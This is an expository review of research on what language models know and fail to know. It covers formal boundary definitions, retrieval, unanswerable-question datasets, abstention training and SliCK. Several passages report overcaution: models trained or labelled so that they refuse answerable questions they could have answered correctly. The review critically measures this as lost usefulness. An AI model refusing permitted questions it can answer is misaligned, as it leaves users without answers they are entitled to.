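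Three students also judged whether 200 of the prompts kept the original meaning, under instructions that allowed bad grammar and harmless gibberish. Between 80.5 and 86.2 per cent did, depending on the model. For Llama 2 the figure was 83.3 per cent. If the same share applies to its successful prompts, about 12 of the 71.36 percentage points came from prompts that had changed the meaning. Removing them would leave about 59 per cent, still more than the 54.78 per cent from the ordinary paraphrases. The search therefore probably finds knowledge that fixed wordings miss, though less than the 71.36 per cent figure suggests.

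### Unknown facts and empty sets

The formulas in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cannot represent things that nobody knows. The survey sorts a base set, defined as all knowledge known to humans, into four types. One type consists of members of this set that are unknown to humans, so it must be empty. The simplest fix is to start with a larger set. Yin and colleagues start with all conceivable knowledge, which would leave room for this type.

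Another difficulty is that, in logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true, because the set has no member for which the statement is false. This affects questions that nobody can answer, such as what existed before the Big Bang. People can write the question, but they can't pair it with an established answer, so Q is empty and T must be empty as well. The question satisfies the condition for a model-agnostic unknown, as intended, but it also satisfies the conditions for a model-specific unknown and for prompt-agnostic knowledge, since both begin with "for every".

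The same thing happens with an ordinary fact that nobody has tested. Q then contains many pairs, but T contains none, so the formula classes the fact as one the model knows regardless of the prompt. If no wording would draw it out, the fact is also classed as unknown to the model. In the survey's explanation of model-specific unknowns, Q must not be empty, but the formula for them omits this requirement. Adding it to that formula, and requiring at least one test for prompt-agnostic knowledge, would solve both problems without changing the idea behind the scheme.

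The survey acknowledges that it has no formal definition of a piece of knowledge, which it represents only by a set of questions and answers. It also acknowledges that it generally assumes models know nothing that humans don't, though there may be exceptions. If a model discovered something new, Q would be empty until people established the answer, and the formulas would class the discovery as unknown regardless of the model.

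### The four types and the grid

The survey suggests that its types can fit the four-way grid. Prompt-agnostic facts become known knowns, prompt-sensitive facts become unknown knowns, and the two unknown types together become known unknowns. It leaves unknown unknowns undefined, on the grounds that researchers have hardly studied them for language models.

This replaces awareness with sensitivity to wording, and the two don't always match. A model might answer one wording of the treaty question correctly and fail on another, while accurately reporting how likely each answer is to be right. Its knowledge is prompt-sensitive, but it is aware of the limits. Another model might answer every wording correctly but reply "no" when asked whether it knows the date. The survey would place this fact among the known knowns, although the model misjudges what it knows.

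The mapping works better with the 2023 version of the grid, whose unknown knowns (facts in memory that a model fails to apply) are close to the survey's prompt-sensitive type. But the known unknowns still don't fit. The chatbot got the opening year of the village school wrong and showed no sign of realising that it lacked the answer. Yet the year is a model-specific unknown, which the survey's mapping classifies as a known unknown.

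The formulas can't distinguish these cases, because they contain only the probabilities of correct answers. A model that answers "I don't know" and one that invents a date both give "1494" a low probability. Defining unknown unknowns would require another measurement, such as how often the model claims to know the answer, and that measurement would also have to cover the facts it does know.

### Searching for questions instead of wordings

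Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, look for the boundary by generating new questions rather than new wordings of the same question. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. A language model with 9 billion parameters, which they assume knows more than the models under test, writes a question, and a smaller model answers it. The program then calculates the entropy of the reply:

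E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of each word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. The reward is the size of the change in entropy since the previous reply. The program uses the reward to update its estimates of which questions are worth asking, and sometimes chooses a question at random to reach new topics.

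Wang and Lu place a question within the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less, and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about 20 per cent of more than 2,000 replies fell in between. Wang and Lu take this as evidence of a clear boundary, but their examples suggest that the split reflects the kind of answer a question calls for. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?", which asks for a name, scored 26.63. "Are there limits to human creativity?" and "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", which invite essays, scored 211.29 and 205.71.

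Reply length probably contributes to this gap. The entropy of a single choice among 100,000 tokens can't exceed about 17 bits, so a score of 170 is presumably a sum over many tokens. If so, a long reply will tend to score higher than a short one, however much the model knows about the subject. The reward also encourages jumps between the extremes, because moving from a question about a name to an open-ended one changes the entropy far more than staying near the supposed boundary.

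Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct. Wang and Lu define the inside of the boundary as questions that a model can answer confidently and accurately, but they sort questions by entropy alone, without checking against a reference answer. In the treaty example, Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so a model could confidently name one treaty without establishing which war the question meant.

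Their comparison with existing datasets suggests that the method may be useful for automatically producing questions that have no definitive answer for anyone, but it hasn't shown where any model's knowledge of ordinary facts ends. On three sets that people had compiled, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions better overall than seven other measures of confidence. The models also scored about as well on the generated questions as on one of these sets, by Amayuelas and colleagues, whose unknown questions have no definitive answer.

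## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge supplied from outside

The formal boundaries describe the knowledge a prompt can elicit from a model, but a prompt can also supply knowledge, as the hint about Columbus did. Parametric knowledge comes from the model's weights, or parameters. Non-parametric knowledge comes from outside the model, through the prompt, a retrieved document or a tool. The survey's parametric boundary excludes non-parametric knowledge.

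### Closed and open books

The distinction took its present form in two papers from 2020. Roberts and colleagues compared their task to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise everything, and compared searching a text collection to an open-book exam. Larger models memorised more, with scores on Natural Questions rising from 25.9 per cent at 220 million parameters to 32.6 per cent at 11 billion. The best retrieval system in their comparison scored 41.5 per cent.

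Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined the two approaches in one system. Its "non-parametric memory" was an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, and its "parametric memory" was the weights of BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. The system answers a question x as follows:

1. A small network turns the question into a list of numbers, and a program finds the passages whose own lists match it best.
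2. The program converts the match scores into a probability for each passage z, written p(z | x).
3. BART reads the question together with each passage and gives every possible answer y a probability, p(y | x, z).
4. The program adds up the results, weighted by passage: p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

Suppose two passages have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and BART gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second. The system then gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.74. This method scored 44.5 per cent on Natural Questions, while a closed-book model more than 20 times the size of BART scored 36.6.

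The weights still contribute to such a system's answers. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system was right 11.8 per cent of the time, although clues in the passages may have helped.

### Known to which system?

Lewis and colleagues also tested changing the index while keeping the weights the same. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a copy of Wikipedia from each date.

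| | 2016 index | 2018 index |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for 2016 leaders | 70% | 12% |
| Correct for 2018 leaders | 4% | 68% |

For this system, whether "Who leads Peru?" is a known question depends on the index it is connected to, and examining the weights wouldn't be enough to tell. Anyone who calls a question "known" therefore has to name any search tool the system uses, the collection it searches and the date of that collection.

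Which of two models scores higher can also depend on whether they are tested alone or with a search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on one set of questions from memory and on another set with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4.5 Opus from memory, by 63.2 per cent to 30.6, but trailed it with search, by 63.9 to 73.2. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search adds.

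### Popular facts and rare ones

Looking things up takes time and money, so developers wanted to know when it was worth doing. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues expected models to memorise facts that people often discuss on the web and to need documents for the rest. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 relations, such as a book's author, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views.

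Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost all the relations, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 16 per cent right, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19 per cent. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since a person's name can suggest a nationality.

The researchers then added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question. GPT-3's results were:

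| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

With retrieval, GPT-3's overall accuracy rose from 34 to 41 per cent, but it got more than a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly from memory wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for only 14 per cent of these questions, compared with 88 per cent of those where retrieval helped. A question that a model can answer from memory may therefore count as unknown when the same model uses search.

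Mallen and colleagues retrieved documents only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each relation. Their best version combined retrieved paragraphs with background passages that GPT-3 wrote, and reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, 5.3 percentage points better than any method that treated all questions alike.

They also predicted that models of practical size would not reach far into the rare facts. Later work supports the link between recall and popularity but suggests that size helps more than they predicted. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well 38 models recall scholarly references, finds that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve. In simplified form, the curve is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = a log N + b log F + c. N is the number of parameters, F is how heavily the training data covers the topic, and a, b and c are constants fitted to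 the results. A larger N can make up for a smaller F, so bigger models recall rarer topics. The fit is loose, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation across 16 of the models. Calderon and colleagues find that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts tested but often fail to recall them. A wrong answer about a rare subject is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that the weights lack the fact.

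### Five ways to reach an answer

Outside knowledge can also come from sources other than documents. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by what a model would have to do to answer them. A model needs only its weights for the first two types in the table and outside help for the other three.

| Type | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An immediate answer | What is the capital of France? |
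| Deliberative | Written reasoning before the answer | I have 3 video games, sell 2 and buy 3 packs of 4. How many do I have? |
| Documentary | An existing text | How do the latest official guidelines code acute bronchitis? |
| Institutional | A person who knows something unwritten | Who in this organisation could best help get a product idea approved? |
| Experimental | A new investigation | Can a machine turn brain activity into a video of a dream in progress? |

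They class everything else as inaccessible. A question's type depends on the model, since a model trained on little medical text may need a document to answer a question that another model can answer directly.

The division is meant to help a system choose its next step when its predictions are uncertain, because a little extra reasoning takes far fewer resources than an experiment. For each possible step, the program by Cooper and colleagues estimates how much the result would reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, then subtracts a multiple of the resources the step requires. It takes the step with the highest score. They tested the program on simulated medical diagnosis, where one possible step is asking the patient a question.

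This scheme separates cases that the formal boundaries group together. A user's dentist and a billing code in a manual the model has never seen are both model-specific unknowns, but the system should ask the user about the dentist and look up the code. The line between direct and deliberative answers is harder to apply. Many current chatbots write out reasoning before they reply, so a tester has to turn the reasoning off to find out which answers needed it.

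### Answers assembled from parts

A model may have stored that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that she was born in 1797, without having stored the answer to "When was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" If it answers correctly without outside help, the answer is parametric. But the model may also fail to combine the two facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The data included every fact on its own and some questions that linked two facts. The model could answer new linked questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a link in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned it. They traced the failure to the model's later layers. The earlier layers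 identified the linking entity (Mary Shelley, in the example), but the later layers had mostly learned to output an answer already found and couldn't use the entity to look up another fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a model's accuracy on such questions can even fall during training while it still recalls both facts.

Some models fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested research models on seven short sentences: three giving people's birth years, three saying that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These results don't carry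 over to large commercial chatbots, which can write down an intermediate answer such as "Mary Shelley" and then answer a simpler question. But they show why a wrong answer to a combined question is poor evidence that the model lacks either fact. A tester should also ask about each fact separately.

Once a model has written "Mary Shelley", the name becomes part of its input. The same is true of the background passages that GPT-3 wrote for itself in the PopQA experiment. But this information originally came from the weights, so Mallen and colleagues count the passages as parametric. The distinction works best if it depends on where information originated, even if that information later became part of the input.

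A hint in the prompt makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the weights or from outside. Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues about Hemingway and found that the retrieved passages mattered most for the first word of each book title. When they gave BART the opening of a clue, up to "The Sun", without any passages, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The title therefore came partly from the hint and partly from the weights.

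One way to check whether a hint gives away the answer is to remove the subject of the question and see whether it can still be answered. The hint about Columbus gives the answer away, because the answer to "What year was it two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic?" is still 1494.

### When a document contradicts the weights

A model that would otherwise answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital may answer "London" if the prompt includes the false claim that London is the capital of Poland. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* treats such cases as prompt-sensitive knowledge. But if any false context counts as another wording of the question, very few facts will remain prompt-agnostic.

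Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested whether 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters favoured a memorised answer or a false one in the prompt. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick and extended it. They combined 218 countries with false capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added five other relations, such as the founders of companies.

When tested without the false statements, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models never named a book's author correctly. They therefore apparently had no memorised answer to override when they repeated a false author from the prompt.

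As in the original experiment, larger models tended to favour memorised answers more often. Most models also favoured them more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did not. These two may have seen enough text to memorise even rarely mentioned countries well, or the word counts used to measure how common each name is may not match their training data. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot had no consistent effect. It reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained Ministral 3 models.

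Wording alone could reverse the result. After the same kind of false statement, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0 per cent of prompts that ended with a standard question, 71 per cent when it continued the sentence "The capital of Poland is", and 95 per cent when that sentence began with "Of course". The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest shift from phrasing, but its detailed results include this 95-point shift. "Of course" may lead the model to favour memorised answers because writers often use it to introduce common knowledge, though the researchers say it is unclear which features of the wording matter.

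Adding text between the false statement and the question also had unpredictable effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of prompts in which one Pythia model favoured the false capital from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in a Ministral model. Inserting a fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim had a more predictable effect, making all 31 models repeat the claim more often.

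The experiment didn't use the chat format that some of the models were trained on. It also allowed only ten tokens per answer, so models that reason before answering had no room to do so. The shifts could be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a test with one wording can't establish that a model generally relies more on documents than on its memory, or the reverse. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that this balance is not a stable property of a model.

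Tests that supply context therefore need several wordings and should report how much the results vary between them. They also need a run without the context. Qwen3-14B, for example, would seem to know almost no capitals if it were judged only by its answers to the standard question.

If an accurate document agrees with what the model has stored in its weights, a correct answer could have come from either. A false document makes it possible to tell the two sources apart, but the result then depends on how the model handles the conflict, which is sensitive to wording. Questions about invented entities avoid both problems because the weights can't contain the answers, although a model may treat invented material differently from real facts.

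A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the search may have failed or the model may not have used a document that contained the answer. GPT-3 got some PopQA questions wrong both with and without retrieval. For 11 per cent of these, or about 5 per cent of all the questions, the retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer. These errors should not be counted as gaps in what the system can find, because the search had found the answer and the model failed to use it.

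## Unknown to everyone or unknown to one model

Some questions that a model fails on are universal unknowns, which nobody can answer. Others have an established answer that the model lacks, and these are the model-specific unknowns of the formal boundaries.

People can label universal unknowns by reading the questions, and the same labels work for every model. To identify model-specific unknowns, researchers have to test each model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that most benchmarks of unanswerable questions classify the questions by type, not by why a particular model can't answer them.

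### Labels from people

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models published in 2022, includes a small set called Known Unknowns. According to Yin and colleagues, it has 23 pairs of multiple-choice questions, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question, and models did barely better on it than random guessing. A single answer changes a model's score on the unanswerable questions by more than 4 percentage points.

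Yin and colleagues built SelfAware in 2023 as a larger alternative. They collected 2,858 seemingly unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the researchers kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from the existing datasets SQuAD (1,487), TriviaQA (668) and HotpotQA (182). To select these, they used a program that compares sentences to find the questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

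SelfAware sorts a sample of 100 of its unanswerable questions into five categories by why they have no answer: completely subjective (27 per cent), no scientific consensus (25), philosophical (23), imagination about the future (15) and too many variables (10). Not all of these are gaps in human knowledge. Whether someone would rather visit space or the deep sea, for example, is a matter of taste. One question with "too many variables" is how long a boy's money will last if he earns 6 dollars and then 18, and spends "3 or 5" dollars a week. It would last eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five at 5 dollars. A chatbot that gave both figures would be more useful than one that declined to answer, but SelfAware's scoring rewards only expressions of uncertainty.

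Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the unknown questions in KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions). Each worker received a category and examples, wrote a question and explained why its answer is unknown. Three workers then voted on whether the category and explanation were right. This produced 3,437 unknown questions, which the researchers matched with 3,447 known ones from the same three datasets that SelfAware uses.

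| Reason for being unknown | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? |
| About the future | 659 | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| False assumption | 520 | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
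| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |

"Unknown" here means that a question has no definitive answer as it stands, which covers more than questions whose answers nobody knows. Anyone with a scale can weigh a watermelon once the asker specifies which one, and a well-informed person can correct a question that assumes Detroit was elected. Questions about the future and unsolved problems are the clearest cases of facts that nobody knows yet, and they make up 32 per cent of the unknown half.

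### Labels from the model's own answers

Cheng and colleagues, whose trivia experiment filled all four cells of the grid, call their labelled questions the Idk ("I don't know") dataset. Each label depends on how many of the model's ten earlier answers to the question were correct, and the usual threshold for "known" was all ten. Nobody had to judge whether a question was answerable, because TriviaQA supplies an answer to every one.

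These labels are specific to one model. To test how much that matters, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from two other models of similar size, Mistral and Baichuan2. With Mistral's labels instead of its own, correct answers fell from 28.57 to 18.35 per cent of the test questions, and refusals of questions that Llama had known rose from 19.24 to 27.68 per cent. With Baichuan2's labels, correct answers fell to 8.85 per cent and these refusals rose to 36.37 per cent.

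Borrowed labels could cause this loss in two ways. They mark as unknown some questions that Llama can answer, and they mark more questions as unknown overall, which teaches a model to refuse more often whatever the question. Cheng and colleagues point to the larger number of "unknown" labels. A comparison that kept this number the same would show how much of the loss comes from mismatched knowledge.

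### What the wording reveals

A reader can often tell from the wording alone that a question is philosophical or about the future. But a factual question such as "When was the Treaty of Tordesillas signed?" may be known to one model and unknown to another, so no method that looks only at the question can be right about both. Wording offers some clues, since models are more likely to lack facts about obscure people than about famous ones, but these clues only help identify questions that are hard for models in general.

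According to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), distinguishing SelfAware's question types is mainly reading comprehension. A model can do this by identifying the nature of each question, without assessing its own knowledge.

Word statistics alone can separate many unanswerable questions from answerable ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The classifier scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and the KUQ questions about future, unsolved, controversial and counterfactual matters. It still scored between 0.89 and 0.91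 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

This classifier doesn't query a language model, so its score can't measure any model's knowledge. It probably works because the answerable questions come from quiz and reading datasets and the unanswerable ones from web forums or crowd workers. Matching questions by meaning evidently didn't remove the difference in style.

However, language models also pick up more than style. Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and then removed everything in the activations that word statistics could predict. The probes still scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on SelfAware. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a similar check on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 at separating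 real from invented countries, and a probe trained on the countries scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The two sets of unanswerable questions share no vocabulary or genre, so the probes must have detected something more general. It could still be a property of the question, such as naming a place that doesn't exist, rather than a sign that the model has detected a gap in its own memory.

### Experiments on transfer

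Amayuelas and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on KUQ and tested them on SelfAware. The F1 score of the 13-billion-parameter chat model rose from 0.469 to 0.739, but that of the 7-billion-parameter chat model fell from 0.659 to 0.615. Because word statistics carry over almost perfectly between the two datasets, the gains are weak evidence about whether a model would also become better at recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

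Cheng and colleagues tested the instruction to admit ignorance on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and ALCUNA. The ALCUNA questions are about artificial entities, made by altering the attributes of existing ones, so no model can have learned about them. The table gives refusals as a share of the questions labelled "unknown", calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Refused when instructed | Refused after training on the Idk dataset |
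|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54% | 84% |
| Natural Questions | 55% | 72% |
| ALCUNA | 92% | 98% |

Under the same instruction, the model declined nearly all the questions about invented entities but only about half of those it had failed to answer reliably. It still answered many of the trivia questions correctly, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately. This is fairly good evidence that recognising questions that nobody can answer and recognising questions that the model itself can't answer are separate abilities.

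The gap may be smaller than it looks. The model usually gets some of the questions that the strict threshold labels "unknown" right, so answering them is reasonable. The ALCUNA test also includes no answerable questions, so any increase in general caution raises the score. This matters most for the 98 per cent figure, because the trained model had become more cautious about trivia questions it could answer.

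Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, ran a test in the other direction, measuring whether a model could detect questions that are incomplete, ambiguous, about the future or based on a false assumption. One method they compared, R-Tuning, teaches a model to express doubt about questions it previously got wrong. Another trained the model on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, and so did not depend on the model's own errors. The table shows average F1 scores on two test sets of 320 questions each, QnotA and KUQP.

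| Model and test set | No training | Trained on AmbigQA | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, QnotA | 0.547 | 0.544 | 0.523 |
| Vicuna, KUQP | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.737 |
| LLaMA2, QnotA | 0.430 | 0.519 | 0.554 |
| LLaMA2, KUQP | 0.330 | 0.614 | 0.654 |

R-Tuning made little difference to Vicuna. It helped LLaMA2 considerably, but training on ambiguous questions produced most of the same gain. LLaMA2 was already overconfident, so almost any training to express uncertainty might have improved its score. The results offer only weak support for the idea that training a model to recognize which questions it gets wrong also helps it recognize questions nobody can answer.

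Even when no one can answer the questions, a probe trained on one kind can fail on another. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on SelfAware that scored about 0.995 on that dataset, then tested them on math problems with missing information. Across six models, the probes scored between 0.46 and 0.57, close to guessing, but for three of the models the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 after the researchers removed the effect of word statistics. They therefore leave open whether models represent the two kinds of question separately.

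None of these experiments trains a model on universal unknowns and then tests it against Idk labels made from its own answers. That would be the most direct test of whether success on SelfAware or KUQ carries over to ordinary gaps in knowledge. To be fair, the test would also have to count how many known questions the model starts refusing.

### The knowable and the unknowable

Statisticians make a related distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the thing being predicted and remains however much one learns. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Vänern, a Swedish lake. If a model is uncertain about the next word after "Vänern is the largest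 lake in", it lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", a model should spread its probability over many words, because many continuations are natural.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not the same as the distinction between what one model doesn't know and what no one knows. Amayuelas and colleagues also use a third term, denotational uncertainty, for doubt about what a question means, and classify their dataset under it.

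| Question | Source of uncertainty | Who lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did my village school open? | Epistemic | The model |
| How many planets are there in the universe? | Epistemic | Everyone |
| Will the next toss of this fair coin be heads? | Aleatoric | Everyone |
| What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | Denotational | Everyone, until the asker says which watermelon |

In ordinary text there is no answer key to show which kind of uncertainty a model has. Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model as a substitute, on the assumption that it has fewer gaps than a small one. Their main experiment works as follows:

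1. Run the small model over a text and select the places where it is uncertain about the next token, for example where its entropy is between 2 and 3 bits. This is as uncertain as an even choice among four to eight tokens.
2. Run the large model over the same text.
3. If the large model's entropy is close to zero, label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it falls in the same range as the small model's, label it "aleatoric-like".
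4. Train a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

They used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model couldn't have memorised the text. They also balanced the two labels and the token just before each selected place. Otherwise a probe could have learned, for instance, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, simple probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 when the large model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. The small model's entropy gave only 0.54. The probes also worked on text unlike their training data, scoring between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and posts from question-and-answer forums. AUROC was lower with Pythia models, at 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

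The scores are high partly because the task left out places where the large model was moderately confident, which made it easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent.

They also tried a method that makes its predictions without a large model. It puts one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt and measures how likely the model is to repeat it, since a model that lacks a fact should be more likely to copy a suggestion. The method scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but was barely better than chance for Pythia.

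These experiments provide better evidence than SelfAware that a model's activations carry information about gaps in its knowledge, because the labels depend on whether a larger model is confident where the small one is uncertain. But the larger model is an imperfect substitute for human knowledge. If a fact appears only in a local archive, both models will probably be uncertain, and the procedure will class the fact as something nobody could predict. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their labels also cover only places where the small model is uncertain, so they miss its confident false statements.

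### Labels that expire

Whether a question is a universal unknown can depend on when it is asked. SelfAware includes a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050, which people will be able to answer in 2050. KUQ's question about the best stock "in 10 years" will remain unanswerable, because the date moves forward whenever someone asks it again.

Unsolved problems have no such timetable. The fifth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a kind of very simple computer, with five internal states and two symbols, can take before it stops. In 2023 nobody had yet proved its value, so a question about it would have fitted KUQ's class of unsolved problems. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge announced a proof that the number is 47,176,870. The collaborators checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step, which is a stricter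 check than most new mathematical results receive.

A model scored against the old label would now lose marks for giving the right number and gain them for claiming that nobody knows. For a model whose training data ended before the proof, the question has changed from a universal unknown to a model-specific one, although the model is the same. Dataset maintainers could date each label and recheck the unsolved problems before each use. They would also need a rule for how much verification a claimed proof needs, since an unchecked one doesn't settle a question.

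Idk labels become outdated for a different reason. They describe the model that produced the ten answers, and further training can change which facts that model recalls.

### Counting refusals only

Researchers still use SelfAware in 2026, but sometimes only its unanswerable questions. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing. On SelfAware, they report only the share of unanswerable questions that each model refuses. On Abstain-Test, their own test set, they also report refusals of answerable questions.

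| Model | SelfAware: unanswerable refused | Abstain-Test: unanswerable refused | Abstain-Test: answerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.3% | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.7% | 56.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 52.2% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 91.4% | 68.1% | 20.4% |

The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores much higher on SelfAware's unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. But on Abstain-Test, it refuses answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Its SelfAware score might reflect a real skill with philosophical and subjective questions, or a habit of declining anything in that style. Refusals on the unanswerable half alone can't distinguish the two, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 100 per cent.

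Liang and colleagues show that a model can score higher on refusing unanswerable questions simply by being more cautious, even if it becomes less useful. Their training normally penalises the model for refusing answerable questions. When they removed the penalty, refusals of unanswerable questions on Abstain-Test rose from 68.1 to 82.4 per cent, but refusals of answerable ones also rose, from 20.4 to 36.2 per cent, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.2 to 46.1 per cent.

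Including SelfAware's answerable half would expose this kind of caution, but it would count refusals as mistakes even when the model doesn't know the answer. That would matter most for weak models such as text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that got only 10.61 per cent of the answerable questions right when Yin and colleagues tested it. Distinguishing these refusals from needless ones requires separate labels for each model, as in the Idk dataset.

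## Sorting facts by repeated sampling

The Idk labels reduce ten answers to either "known" or "unknown". SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) collects 170 answers to each question and uses them to sort questions into four categories. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to know what happens when fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, teaches a model new facts, so they first had to establish which facts were new to the model.

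### From 170 answers to four categories

They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in its base version, which nobody had yet trained to follow instructions. To show such a model what kind of reply they wanted, they put four solved examples before each question. A question about Ron Konopka's occupation, for instance, comes after four questions about other people's, with the answers "film director", "actor", "philosopher" and "politician". The procedure is as follows:

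1. Make ten prompts, each with a different random set of four solved examples about the same relation as the question.
2. Run greedy decoding once on each prompt, which gives ten answers.
3. Sample 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, which gives another 160.
4. Compare every answer with the reference answer by exact match.
5. Calculate the share of correct answers, separately for the greedy and the sampled ones.

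Each share is an estimate of P_correct, the probability that the model gives the reference answer to a question at a particular temperature when the solved examples are chosen at random. The two estimates determine the category.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
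| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

For Toledo District in Belize, some prompts produced "Punta Gorda" and others produced "Belmopan", the national capital. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers. For Benedict, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Gekhman and colleagues count the first three categories as known because, they reason, a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes gives the correct answer.

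The ten prompts contain different solved examples, but the question is always worded the same way. A fact that SliCK labels Unknown could therefore still be prompt-sensitive under the formal boundary definitions, because the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

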